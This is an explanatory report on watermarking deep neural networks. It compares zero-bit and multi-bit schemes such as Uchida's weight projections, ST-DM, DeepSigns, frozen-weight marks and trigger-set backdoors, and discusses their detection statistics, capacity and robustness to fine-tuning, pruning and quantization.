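# Zero-bit and multi-bit watermarks for deep neural networks: detection, capacity and robustness

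## What zero-bit and multi-bit watermarks are

A watermark for a deep neural network is a hidden mark that the network's maker puts in it to later recognise the network, or a copy of it, in someone else's hands. Training a large network takes scarce data, expensive hardware and skilled people, but copying the finished model takes almost no resources. Watermarking comes from digital media, where rights holders have marked images, audio and video since the 1990s.

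In late January 2024 a pseudonymous user posted a language model called "miqu-1-70b" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mensch blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and described the leaked copy as quantised and watermarked. Neither that article nor The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported what the mark contained or whether Mistral used it to trace the leak.

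A company in that position wants to know whether the model is its own and, if it gave copies to several customers, whose copy leaked. A zero-bit watermark helps only with ownership, because its test shows just whether the known mark is present. A multi-bit watermark carries a sequence of bits that the company can read back. If each customer's copy carries a different sequence, the bits also identify the customer.

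### Counting the possible outputs

Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, distinguish zero-bit from multi-bit watermarks by how many different outputs the test can produce. A zero-bit detector has 2. A decoder that only reads N bits has 2^N, one for each sequence. A procedure that first checks for a mark and then reads it has 2^N + 1, because it can also output "no mark". Setting N to zero in 2^N + 1 gives 2, the number of outputs of a zero-bit detector. The name fits because only one mark is possible, so it takes zero bits to identify it. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Learning Models* (Abduljabbar and Younis, 2026) at one point uses the term "single-bit system" instead, presumably counting the yes-or-no answer as the bit.

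Suppose a company has 16 customers and marks each customer's copy of a model with a different four-bit number. A plain four-bit decoder outputs one of those numbers even when it is run on a stranger's unmarked model, so the result always matches a customer. The decoder needs a seventeenth output, for "no watermark", to indicate that none of the numbers is present.

Zero-bit and multi-bit watermarks also differ in what the verifier knows beforehand. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) explains that a multi-bit decoder must extract a message it hasn't been given, while a zero-bit detector only checks for a specific mark it already has.

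It follows that an owner can turn any multi-bit scheme into a zero-bit one. The owner embeds a fixed message, extracts whatever bits the suspect model now yields, and counts how many agree with the original. The doctoral thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) sets out the usual test. If each bit from an unmarked model agrees by chance with probability one half, the number of agreements S among n bits follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value for s agreements is

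p = P(S ≥ s) = Σ C(n, i) / 2^n, summed over i from s to n.

The p-value is the chance that an unmarked model would match at least that well. If a 32-bit message comes back with two bits wrong, the p-value is (1 + 32 + 496) / 2^32, or about one in eight million, so there is little doubt that the mark is present. But the message is still wrong, and a company that read it as a customer number would look up the wrong customer or none.

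*Let Watermarks Speak* (2024), a paper on marking text, notes that a zero-bit scheme can also be made to carry bits by embedding the mark to signal a 1 and leaving it out to signal a 0.

Multi-bit and zero-bit watermarks have different error measures because their outputs differ. The basic measure for a multi-bit mark is the bit error rate, the share of message bits read wrongly. A zero-bit mark has two measures, the probability of a false alarm, where a model without the mark passes the test, and the probability of a miss, where a marked model fails it. A stricter threshold lowers false alarms and raises misses. Li and colleagues observe that an embedder can fairly easily bring misses to zero on an unmodified model, but no design can guarantee zero false alarms; the owner can only estimate their probability and keep it small.

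### Key, payload and message

A zero-bit watermark has a secret key but no message. The formal definitions in *Let Watermarks Speak* give zero-bit and multi-bit watermarks the same three procedures: generate a key, embed with the key, and detect with the key. The two kinds differ in the set of signals the embedder can choose from, which has only one member in the zero-bit scheme.

*Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2021) illustrates the difference with an image-marking method that has a zero-bit and a multi-bit version. In both, a trained network first turns an image into a vector of features, x. In the zero-bit version, the key is a secret unit vector a, and the detector reports a mark when |x·a| > ‖x‖ cos θ, meaning that x lies within an angle θ of the line through a. In the multi-bit version, the key is a set of secret directions at right angles to each other, one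 per bit, and the decoder reads each bit from the sign of x's projection onto its direction. The verifier uses the key to find the mark in both versions, but the key doesn't identify who received the image.

A long key therefore does not imply a large payload. The payload is the J bits of identity information that the owner wants to convey. The message is the L bits that the owner embeds, and L is at least J because owners often add redundancy. A company might write each four-bit customer number three times, which makes J = 4 and L = 12. A majority vote over the three copies then corrects one wrong reading of any bit, but the message can still distinguish only 16 customers.

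With a zero-bit scheme, the same company could mark each customer's copy using a different key, then identify the customer behind a leaked model by running 16 tests, one for each key. But the work grows with the number of customers, and each added test is another chance of a false alarm.

A watermark can embed many bits even if its detector reports only whether the mark is present. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marks an image classifier by training it to give chosen labels to a set of secret inputs. The owner generates these noise-like inputs as a chain, by repeatedly applying a one-way hash function to a secret seed. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, rewritten as a number in base C, where C is the number of classes. With eight classes, each label holds three bits, so 100 inputs would hold 300 bits of the signature. However, the verifier already has the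 signature and compares the number of matching labels with a threshold to decide whether the mark is present. Classified by its detector's output, this is a zero-bit watermark.

Reviewers do not always apply the label in this way. A scheme by Tartaglione and colleagues fixes a secret selection of weights before training and keeps them frozen. Li and colleagues class it as zero-bit, while Abduljabbar and Younis list it as multi-bit with a capacity of 3,306 bytes, more than 26,000 bits. The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues count the test's output, while Abduljabbar and Younis count what is stored in the network. This report uses "zero-bit" only to describe the detector's output.

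### The network, and what happens to it after release

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. The weights, often millions or billions of numbers, set how strongly one unit influences the next, and they stay fixed after training. The activations are the values the units take as the network processes an input, so they change with each input. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

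Watermarking is possible because a large network can usually do its task about equally well with many different weight settings. The owner steers training towards a setting that also encodes the mark, typically by adding a second term to the loss that is high when the mark is read incorrectly. In 2021 Li and colleagues argued that an owner could not simply write a mark into the weights, because the damage to performance would be hard to predict. Later work has loosened that restriction. Abduljabbar and Younis describe a group of methods that mark a network after training, including one that spreads the bits directly over a finished model's weights.

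Once users have the model, they change it, mostly for ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, usually to adapt the model to another task, and shifts the weights. Pruning makes a model smaller by setting weights close to zero to exactly zero or by removing whole units that contribute little. The leaked Mistral model had been quantized, which means that each weight was stored with fewer digits so that the model could run on weaker hardware.

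Other changes are useful mainly to someone who wants to remove or dispute the mark. Overwriting embeds a second watermark in a model that already has one. Copying by query does not change the original model. The copier sends it many inputs and trains a new network, called a surrogate, on the answers. The surrogate receives none of the original's weights, so a mark can reach it only through the behaviour it learns. Li and colleagues use "robustness" for survival under ordinary processing and "security" for survival against an adversary. This distinction is not always clear in practice, since Choi and colleagues count fine-tuning and pruning among the removal attacks.

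### Where the verifier looks

White-box verification requires access to the model's weights or activations. Black-box verification requires only sending queries and seeing the answers, which is often all an owner can do when a suspect model runs behind someone else's online service.

Li and colleagues also distinguish static from dynamic watermarks, a distinction that has no counterpart in watermarking photographs or recordings. A static watermark is stored in the network's weights, and the verifier reads it without running the network. A dynamic watermark is encoded in how the network behaves on particular inputs. When those inputs are a secret trigger set, on which the owner trained the network to give chosen outputs, they serve as the watermark key.

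| Type of mark | What the verifier reads | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The weights | White-box |
| Dynamic, in activations | Values inside the network on chosen inputs | White-box |
| Dynamic, in outputs | Answers to a trigger set | Black-box |

The 2026 review by Abduljabbar and Younis describes two further categories. Gray-box schemes embed the watermark inside the network and verify it through the network's behaviour. No-box schemes verify it without any access to the model, for example by reading a mark that every generated image carries.

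White-box methods have used both kinds of watermark from early on. Black-box methods have tended to be zero-bit, which Li and colleagues attribute to the limited expressiveness of answers to queries. Abduljabbar and Younis still say in 2026 that most black-box work is zero-bit, but their comparison table labels eight of its thirteen purely black-box schemes multi-bit. Some of the eight mark a network's output images, which have plenty of room for a message. Others are trigger-set schemes, and for those it is worth checking whether a decoder outputs a message or a detector only compares labels known in advance.

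Terms other than "zero-bit" and "multi-bit" are also used inconsistently. *SEAL* (2025) reserves "model watermarking" for information placed in weights or activations. It uses "content watermarking" for putting statistical patterns into a model's outputs, and "model fingerprinting" for telling model families apart. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) includes planted watermarks under "model fingerprinting". In the older media literature, a fingerprint is often a different mark in each recipient's copy.

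### Fidelity, robustness and capacity

Watermark designers commonly draw their requirements as a triangle of fidelity, robustness and capacity. Fidelity is how well the marked network still does its ordinary task. For a classifier, this is measured by comparing its test error with that of an unmarked network. Robustness is how well the mark survives changes to the network. Li and colleagues define capacity as the number of bits in the message. This report uses a more demanding definition, the largest payload that a decoder can recover reliably under stated limits on damage to the model and on later modification.

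Capacity and robustness conflict because the bits of a message share a limited number of weights. If an owner divides 4,096 weights among 64 bits, each bit has 64 weights, and a disturbance that changes a few of them need not flip the bit. If the owner divides the same weights among 1,024 bits, each bit has only four, and changing a few can flip it. Error-correcting codes do not remove the conflict, because their redundant bits use capacity that the payload could have used. Real schemes often use the same weights for several bits, but the weights still have to satisfy more conditions at once as the message grows.

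Fidelity may constrain watermarks less in networks than in images. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* cites a 2024 result by Tondi and colleagues that a mark's effect on performance is only weakly linked to the other requirements, unless the owner also needs the mark to stay secret. A network with enough spare weights can apparently carry a strong mark and still perform its task.

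Sources disagree about where zero-bit marks belong in the triangle. Li and colleagues say capacity does not apply to these marks, since they carry no payload. The thesis instead ties a zero-bit mark's "payload" to the p-value of its detection test. That view seems more useful for comparing the two kinds, because a mark that must keep false alarms to one in a billion needs more of the network than one that can tolerate one in a hundred.

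Li and colleagues also state that zero-bit watermarking is generally more robust than multi-bit watermarking. The claim is common and plausible, but it needs testing. Their main example for networks is the frozen-weight scheme of Tartaglione and colleagues, which also uses a loss designed to protect the marked weights, so its good results can't be attributed solely to the absence of a message. The two kinds of watermark are also judged by different standards. For example, recovering the 32-bit message above with two errors would count as a failed decoding but a clear detection, even though the network and the mark are the same.

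*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) offers some support from watermarked text. It measured how often detectors recognised marked passages with the false-alarm rate held at 1%. For every scheme compared, the detection rate fell as the payload grew, at a fixed text length and a fixed effect on quality. The size of this penalty in text is a poor guide to its size in a model, because a passage has a limited number of words to hold a mark, while a network may have millions of spare weights. A fair test on models would hold the network, the loss of accuracy and the false-alarm probability constant, and vary only the payload.

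## Writing a message into weights and activations

Research on watermarking neural networks began with a multi-bit scheme. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier so that the weights of one layer also encoded a secret message. Two later methods keep most of this design. Spread-transform dither modulation (ST-DM) changes how the decoder reads a bit, and DeepSigns moves the bits from the weights to the activations.

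### The basic scheme

Uchida and colleagues put the message in a convolutional layer, which scans an image with many small pattern detectors called filters.

1. The owner averages the layer's filters and writes the result as a list of numbers, the vector w. In the main test the layer had 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights each, so w had 576 entries.
2. The owner draws a secret matrix X with one row per message bit and one column per entry of w. Its entries are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. X is the watermark key and stays fixed.
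3. The owner trains the network on a loss with two terms, E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w). E₀ is the ordinary loss for the network's task, E_R is high when the message reads wrongly, and λ sets the balance between them. Uchida and colleagues used λ = 0.01.
4. To read bit j, the decoder multiplies row X_j by w entry by entry and adds up the products. If this sum, the projection X_j·w, is zero or more, the bit is 1. If it is negative, the bit is 0.

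The averaging is necessary because the order of the filters is arbitrary. Anyone could shuffle them, and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, without changing the network's output, and the average would also stay the same.

The message term of the loss is a cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions:

E_R(w) = −Σ [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)], where y_j = σ(X_j·w) and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

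Here b_j is the bit the owner wants to embed, and the sigmoid σ maps the projection to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is small when the projection is well above zero for b_j = 1, or well below zero for b_j = 0.

This is equivalent to training a perceptron, a one-layer classifier, with the rows of X as fixed inputs and w as the weights that training adjusts. *DICTION* (2022), which presents a later white-box scheme, recast the method as perceptron training and obtained exactly the same performance. Given any finished network, someone could also keep w fixed and look for a matrix X that extracts a message of their choice, so extracted bits alone do not prove ownership.

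### A two-bit example

Suppose w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), and the key has the rows X₁ = (1, −1, 0.5) and X₂ = (−1, 0.5, −0.5). The projections are

X₁·w = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5

X₂·w = −0.2 − 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.45

and the decoder reads the bits 1 and 0.

If the owner wants the message to be 1 and 1, the second projection has to rise to zero or above. For a bit that should be 1, each training step adds a small multiple of (1 − y_j)X_j to w. Here y₂ is about 0.39, so the step adds a small multiple of 0.61 × (−1, 0.5, −0.5), which lowers the first and third weights and raises the second. As the projection rises above zero, y₂ approaches 1 and the updates shrink.

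However, the same push also flips the first bit. Adding 0.3 × X₂ to w gives (−0.1, 0.05, 0.25), which raises the second projection to 0 and changes its bit to 1, but lowers the first projection from 0.5 to −0.025 and changes its bit to 0. The two rows point in nearly opposite directions, so a step along one lowers the projection onto the other. Training therefore has to find weights that give the correct bit for both rows, such as w = (−0.4, −0.4, 0.2), where both projections equal 0.1.

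Conflicts this severe are unlikely in a real layer. Two random rows of 576 entries are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so training can move one projection without much effect on any other. But the small conflicts add up as the message grows.

### Why the key is random and the owner has to train

Uchida and colleagues compared the random key with two simpler ones. A "direct" key ties each bit to the sign of a single entry of w, and a "difference" key ties it to the difference between two entries. They tested all three with a 256-bit message on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The unmarked network misclassified 8.04% of the test images, compared with 8.21% for the direct key, 8.37% for the difference key and 7.97% for the random key. The simpler keys also visibly distorted the layer's weights, because a few entries had to change a lot. With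 a random key, every bit depends on all 576 entries, so each entry needs to change only slightly.

Every message in these experiments was all ones. This makes no difference for the random key, because flipping the signs in a row turns a 1 into a 0, and the flipped row was equally likely to be drawn. For the direct key, it probably exaggerated the distortion, since every marked entry had to be positive.

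The researchers also tried to write the message into a finished network without further training on its task. They looked for the smallest change to w that would let the bits be read correctly. At a setting strong enough to get every bit right, test error rose from 8.04% to 10.57%.

Adding the message while fine-tuning a trained network worked much better. The test error was 7.70%, compared with 7.66% for a network given the same fine-tuning without a message. This makes it practical for a company with many customers to train the network once, then fine-tune each customer's copy with a different message.

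### ST-DM: several acceptable values for each bit

In the basic scheme, a projection of −8 has to move to zero to encode a 1. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (Li, Tondi and Barni, 2020) shortens this distance with a technique from media watermarking. The technique, ST-DM, divides the number line into short cells that alternate between 0 and 1. The decoder computes the same projection but reads the bit from the cell that contains it.

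The classic version uses two interleaved grids with spacing Δ. The points kΔ, for every whole number k, stand for 0, and the points kΔ + Δ/2 stand for 1. The decoder finds the grid point nearest to the projection and outputs its bit. Because each bit has many acceptable values, a projection needs to move at most Δ/4 to reach a region that decodes to the right bit.

Sharp cell edges are a problem for training, which adjusts weights by following slopes. Inside a cell the output is flat, and at the edge it jumps. Li, Tondi and Barni therefore used a smooth wave instead:

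y_j = σ(α sin(β X_j·w)), with α = β = 10.

The bit is 1 where the sine is positive and 0 where it is negative. The cells are π/β wide, or about 0.31, and α sets how steep their edges are.

In the two-bit example, this decoder reads the projections 0.5 and −0.45 as 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, because sin(5) is negative and sin(−4.5) is positive. To write 1 and 1, the owner can leave the second projection where it is and raise the first to just above 0.63. This is a change of about 0.13, compared with 0.45 in the basic scheme.

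The drawback of ST-DM is a smaller safety margin. In the basic scheme, training can push a projection far from the single boundary at zero, so later changes to the weights are unlikely to flip the bit. An ST-DM cell has a boundary on each side, so a projection is never more than about 0.16 from the nearest one.

Training can also fail to embed the message if the cells are too narrow. With a 1,024-bit message, β = 10 gave no bit errors, but β = 30, which makes the cells a third as wide, gave a bit error rate of 48%, about the same as guessing.

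ST-DM helped mainly with long messages. With 256 bits, neither scheme had consistently lower test error. With 1,024 bits in the smallest of the three layers tested, the error was 7.63% for ST-DM and 8.90% for the basic scheme. This difference is more credible because Li, Tondi and Barni tuned both schemes before comparing them. A steeper sigmoid had already cut the basic scheme's error from 12.11% to 8.90% and removed all its bit errors. ST-DM also had a somewhat higher maximum payload.

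### DeepSigns: bits in average activations

*DeepSigns* (Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) encodes the message in a hidden layer's activations on certain images. The owner picks one or more of the classifier's classes, such as pictures of the digit zero, and runs a secret selection of images from each class through the network. The owner then averages the layer's activations over each class's selected images to get a mean vector μ for that class.

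Much as in the basic scheme, the decoder then multiplies μ by a secret random matrix A with N columns and reads each of the N results as 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. With s classes, the message has s × N bits. The key consists of the chosen classes, the images and the matrix. In the experiments, the images made up 1% of the training data.

To embed the message, the owner adds two terms to the loss. One is the cross-entropy from the basic scheme, now calculated from μ instead of w. The other pulls the activations for each class towards their mean and keeps the means of different classes apart. Tight clusters make the means stable enough for the owner to estimate later from a limited number of images. The revised conference version of *DeepSigns* applies this clustering term only to the classes that carry the message.

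The 2021 survey by Li and colleagues gives two sets of message lengths for DeepSigns, which come from different experiments in the original paper. The survey's text gives the limits that Rouhani and colleagues reached when they tested capacity, which were 64 bits for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 128 bits for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. Its table instead lists the lengths they used when they measured accuracy, which were 4, 4 and 128 bits for the same networks.

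Even the limits are low compared with the 256 bits that the basic scheme routinely carried in its tests. The payloads that Rouhani and colleagues reported do not support their argument that weights restrict capacity and activations offer more flexibility. In their capacity test, accuracy fell and bit errors rose as the message grew. One likely reason is that a class mean has only as many entries as the layer has units, 512 in the MNIST network. These means must also keep the classes apart so that the network can classify images.

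The difference in message length hardly matters for identifying customers, since 64 bits can distinguish more customers than any company will have. It matters more for redundancy, because a short message leaves little room for error-correcting bits.

### Accuracy, fine-tuning and pruning

None of the three schemes reduced the network's accuracy on its ordinary task by much in their authors' own tests. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified, or the range where the authors marked several layers in turn.

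| Scheme | Network and data | Message | Unmarked error | Marked error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scheme | Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 256 bits | 8.04% | 7.92–7.98% |
| ST-DM | Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 256 bits | 8.73% | 8.15–8.20% |
| DeepSigns | Small network, MNIST | 4 bits | 1.46% | 1.87% |
| DeepSigns | Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 4 bits | 21.53% | 19.30% |
| DeepSigns | Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 128 bits | 8.58% | 7.98% |

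In four of the five rows, the marked network did better than the unmarked one. Li, Tondi and Barni suggest that the extra loss terms reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise its training data, as do Rouhani and colleagues. Chance could also explain some of the gains. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the drop in error from 8.04% to 7.92% is only 12 images. Error rates for the unmarked wide residual networks, which different groups trained with different settings, vary by up to 0.69 percentage points, more than any mark changed the error on that type of network.

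Uchida and colleagues tested fine-tuning by training marked networks again without the message term. All 256 bits survived, both when they reused CIFAR-10 and when they switched from Caltech-101, another collection of photographs, to CIFAR-10.

The survey also reports zero bit errors for this scheme after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning. That result comes from the re-test by Li, Tondi and Barni, who found no errors in either the basic scheme or ST-DM after 20 or even 120 epochs on CIFAR-10.

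But when Li, Tondi and Barni retrained the networks on photographs of traffic signs, bit errors rose significantly in both schemes. The switch from Caltech-101 to CIFAR-10 may have succeeded where this one failed because the tests used different layers as well as different data. The steeper sigmoid in the re-test may also have contributed. It brings y_j within 1% of its target at a projection of only 0.5, compared with about 5 for the original sigmoid. Training could therefore stop enlarging the projection sooner, leaving a smaller margin against bit errors.

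DeepSigns had no bit errors after 200 epochs of fine-tuning on any of its three networks. Two of those results are weak evidence because the networks carried only four-bit messages, which an unmarked network would match by chance one time in 16. The small CIFAR-10 network also fell to about 60% accuracy during fine-tuning, which would have made it much less useful. The wide residual network is a much better test because it carried 128 bits and kept its accuracy of about 92%.

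In the pruning tests, Uchida and colleagues set the smallest weights in the marked layer to zero. All 256 bits were still correct with 65% of the weights removed, and only two were wrong at 80%. Small weights add little to a projection, so removing them rarely changes its sign. The researchers did not report how well the pruned network still classified images.

Li, Tondi and Barni measured both, but removed weights at random. Classification error was already well above normal with 30% of the layer's weights removed, while ST-DM made its first bit errors at 70%, when the basic scheme still had none. But random removal without retraining damages a network unusually badly. People who prune a model for use normally remove the least important weights and then retrain it, so the network may stay useful at pruning rates where a watermark begins to fail.

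Rouhani and colleagues retrained after pruning and reported that DeepSigns survived the removal of 80% of the weights in the wide residual network, which they contrasted with 65% for the basic scheme. The same group later tested both schemes side by side in *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2018). They put 128-bit messages in the same layer of the same network and found the mark in the weights slightly more robust to pruning than the mark in the activations. This comparison is more reliable because it does not combine results from separate experiments. DeepSigns had a clearer advantage against overwriting.

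### Marks that show in the weights

Ideally, nobody without the key can tell that a network is marked, since anyone who notices a mark may try to remove it. Uchida and colleagues plotted the weights of the marked layer and found that embedding with a random key left the weight distribution almost unchanged. They counted this in the scheme's favour but called for more thorough tests.

Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) showed in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* that the scheme's mark is easy to detect from the statistics of the weights. The standard deviation of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread, grows with the length of the message, so longer messages are easier to detect. An adversary can also use this growth to help overwrite the mark.

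The cross-entropy loss probably explains much of the effect. It never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing each projection further from the boundary even after its bit is correct. A longer message adds more of these pushes to the same weights.

The training algorithm can make the mark far more obvious. In *Adam and the Ants*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020) embedded messages in an image-denoising network using two common algorithms, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Stochastic gradient descent, the type of algorithm Uchida and colleagues had used, changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. It left the distribution of the weights largely intact. Adam gathered the weights into two tall spikes, one on either side of zero.

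The spikes appear because Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. For the watermark term, this removes most of the differences in gradient size, leaving little more than the sign. Many weights then move at the same speed, even though the entries of the random key differ widely. A histogram would make the mark easy to see, so the reassuring plots from 2017 apply only to networks trained in a similar way.

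### Later designs

Several later schemes address these weaknesses. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González kept Adam but ran it on a secretly transformed version of the weights. Transforming the result back mixed the step sizes together again, and the spikes largely disappeared. The distribution changed about as little as with stochastic gradient descent, and the mark survived pruning better.

*RIGA* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) trains the marked network to hide its watermark from a second network, which is trained to distinguish marked weights from those of ordinary networks. It also replaces the fixed matrix X with a third network, trained to extract the message from the marked weights and to output random messages for any others. In the paper's experiments, the mark was hard to detect, did not reduce accuracy and resisted the removal attacks known at the time. However, the owner first needs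 a batch of comparable unmarked networks as examples, which would be very expensive for a large model.

Retraining for a new task remained a problem, as the traffic-sign test had shown. In *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) traced this problem to embedding the message through a loss term. Training determines how that term is satisfied, so the owner doesn't control which weights carry the message or how large those weights are.

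One scheme sets the marked weights before training. The key selects their positions and supplies a random sequence that spreads each bit over many weights. The owner makes these weights large enough to withstand later changes, keeps their distribution as close as possible to that of the other weights, and freezes them while training the rest of the network. The message survived pruning, quantization and retraining for a different task.

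According to Tondi and colleagues, the zero-bit frozen-weight scheme of Tartaglione and colleagues does not survive retraining for a different task. In this case, the multi-bit mark was more robust.

*White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model* (2023) adds a test for whether a network holds any message. It uses a constant-weight code, in which every permitted message contains the same number of ones. Embedding such a message gives the selected weights a statistical bias that ordinary weights should not have. A detector can check for this bias to distinguish a message from a random sequence.

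## Marking a model so that only presence can be tested

A zero-bit detector only has to recognise a mark that the owner already knows, so the mark need not make sense to anyone else. One method fixes a secret selection of a network's weights, which the owner later inspects. Another trains the network to give unusual answers to secret inputs, so the owner can test a suspect model just by querying it.

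### Frozen weights

Tartaglione, Grangetto and colleagues (2021), in *Delving in the loss landscape to embed robust watermarks into neural networks*, hid a small colour picture in a network before training it.

1. The owner rescales each colour value in the picture to a number x between 0 and 1.
2. For each value, a random number generator seeded with the secret key picks a layer and then a weight in that layer. This scatters the picture over the whole network.
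3. The owner sets each chosen weight to w = 2σ(x − 0.5) + μ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the network's random starting weights.
4. Training adjusts all the other weights and leaves the chosen ones alone.

In the tests, μ was 0 and σ was 0.01, so a colour value of 0.8 became a weight of 0.006. To check a suspect network, the owner reverses the formula on the weights at the secret positions and correlates the recovered values with the original picture. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated values. With 1,800 values, an unrelated network would rarely score above 0.07.

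Freezing protects the mark only while the owner is training the network. Anyone who fine-tunes it later can change every weight. Tartaglione and colleagues therefore trained the free weights to make the network depend on the frozen ones. At each step, the owner makes R temporary copies of the network and adds a little random noise to the frozen weights in each copy. The free weights then change according to

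w ← w − η ∂L/∂w + γg,

where L is the ordinary loss, g is the average slope of the loss in the noisy copies, and η and γ set the step sizes. The η term lowers the loss of the real network, and the γ term raises the loss of the noisy copies. The network ends up working well with the frozen weights as they are, and badly if they change. Fine-tuning moves weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, so it should tend to push these weights back when they drift.

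In a test on MNIST, the picture occupied 1,800 weights, or 0.4% of the network. According to Li and colleagues' table, the correlation after 50 more epochs of training on the same data was 99.998% with 16 noisy copies (R = 16) and 99.900% in the control, which had none (R = 0). Tartaglione and colleagues write that the control's mark "tends to vanish", but a detector would easily recognise it. The extra training made more difference on two CIFAR-10 networks that held 3,306 values each. With four noisy copies, the correlation stayed very close to 1, while the control's fell by several percentage points but apparently stayed above 0.9.

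These results are less impressive than they look, because further training on the same data is unlikely to change the weights much. Tondi and colleagues report a failure after retraining for a different task. This probably happens because the protection depends on the loss for the original task. New data produce a different loss, and changing the frozen weights may lower it.

The extra training reduced accuracy only slightly. Test error on MNIST was 0.78% for the control and 0.85% with R = 16, and for one of the CIFAR-10 networks it was 7.14% for the control and 7.29% with R = 4. The controls also contain frozen weights, so these figures do not measure how freezing itself affects accuracy.

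The mark also withstood quantization. On MNIST, it faded only when each weight had fewer than four bits, when the network also began to misclassify more digits. One CIFAR-10 network was already losing accuracy at 12 bits, but the correlation stayed near 1 down to eight bits. The researchers had expected this, since each colour value in the picture has only eight bits.

The mark is zero-bit because the detector reduces these thousands of numbers to a single correlation and compares it with a threshold. If the owner used a different picture for each customer's copy and read it back, the same frozen weights would carry a message, as fixed weights do in *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights*.

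### Secret inputs with chosen labels

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) marked a network's behaviour by giving it a backdoor. A backdoored network gives chosen wrong answers to particular inputs and behaves normally on all others. Here the owner installs the backdoor and keeps the inputs secret, though security researchers usually treat backdoors as attacks.

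The trigger set consisted of 100 abstract images. For each image, the owner drew a label at random from the network's classes, excluding the one an unmarked network would have chosen. The owner can include these images in training from the start or add them once the network has learned its task. Nothing in an abstract image suggests "truck" or "frog", so the network has to memorise which label goes with each image.

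To test a suspect model, the owner submits the 100 images and counts how many receive their chosen labels. The detector reports a mark if the count exceeds a threshold, which the owner sets by working out how many matches an unmarked model could produce by chance.

Adi and colleagues also define when such a mark is hard to remove. Anyone can remove it by training a new model from scratch or by damaging the model until it is useless, so the definition excludes both cases. It requires that someone without the trigger set need as long to remove the backdoor while keeping the model accurate as to make any other starting model equally accurate. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real network meets this standard.

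One such experiment fine-tuned marked networks for 20 epochs on STL-10, a different collection of photographs. Li and colleagues report that a network originally trained on CIFAR-10 still gave the chosen label for 72% of the trigger images, and one originally trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, did so for 62%.

The watermark is still clearly detectable when the network matches only 62 of the 100 labels. STL-10 has ten classes, so a network guessing at random would match only about ten of the labels and would practically never match 62. A decoder reading a message from the same labels would get 38 of its 100 symbols wrong.

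### Choosing the triggers

An unmarked network is unlikely to give abstract images the chosen labels, and learning those labels hardly interferes with the ordinary task. But someone who runs a stolen model as an online service could notice the strange queries and refuse to answer them. Li and colleagues also expected fine-tuning to erase such marks easily, because the network can learn the triggers with features it does not need for anything else.

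Ordinary inputs can also serve as triggers, and no filter can recognise these queries by their appearance. Margin-based watermarking, for example, gives random labels to unaltered training images and trains the network to predict those labels with a wide margin. However, the network then has to misclassify one photograph while correctly classifying others much like it. Li and colleagues expected triggers of this kind to affect accuracy more, but to be harder to separate from the task and so harder to remove.

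Frontier stitching, a scheme by Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, uses inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change to an image changes the network's answer. The owner adds slight disturbances to ordinary images. Some of the disturbed images fool the network, while others come close to the boundary without crossing it. The owner then fine-tunes the network to classify both kinds correctly. Including both kinds keeps the boundary from moving far, as Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*.

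This gives the owner natural-looking queries and a mark that barely alters the network. However, the expected answers are the correct ones, so an unrelated network that happens to resist such disturbances could also pass the test. Adi and colleagues also objected in 2018 that the scheme relies on the same disturbed images fooling different models, and that it was unclear when they would. Inputs so close to the boundary may also change label after slight fine-tuning.

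Triggers can also be words. *VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) marks language models for medicine, finance and law without any training. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. The owner picks a rare fragment and replaces its embedding with a slightly altered copy of a common specialist term's embedding. The model should then treat the two as synonyms. To test a suspect service, the owner submits pairs of texts that differ only in this substitution and checks whether the answers agree.

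Embedding the mark takes a few seconds, and Cheng and colleagues report that it survives pruning, as well as quantization mild enough to leave the model useful. A digital signature made with the owner's private key determines which rare fragments serve as triggers. The detector checks only substitutions the owner already knows, so this is still a zero-bit mark.

### Fine-tuning tests since 2025

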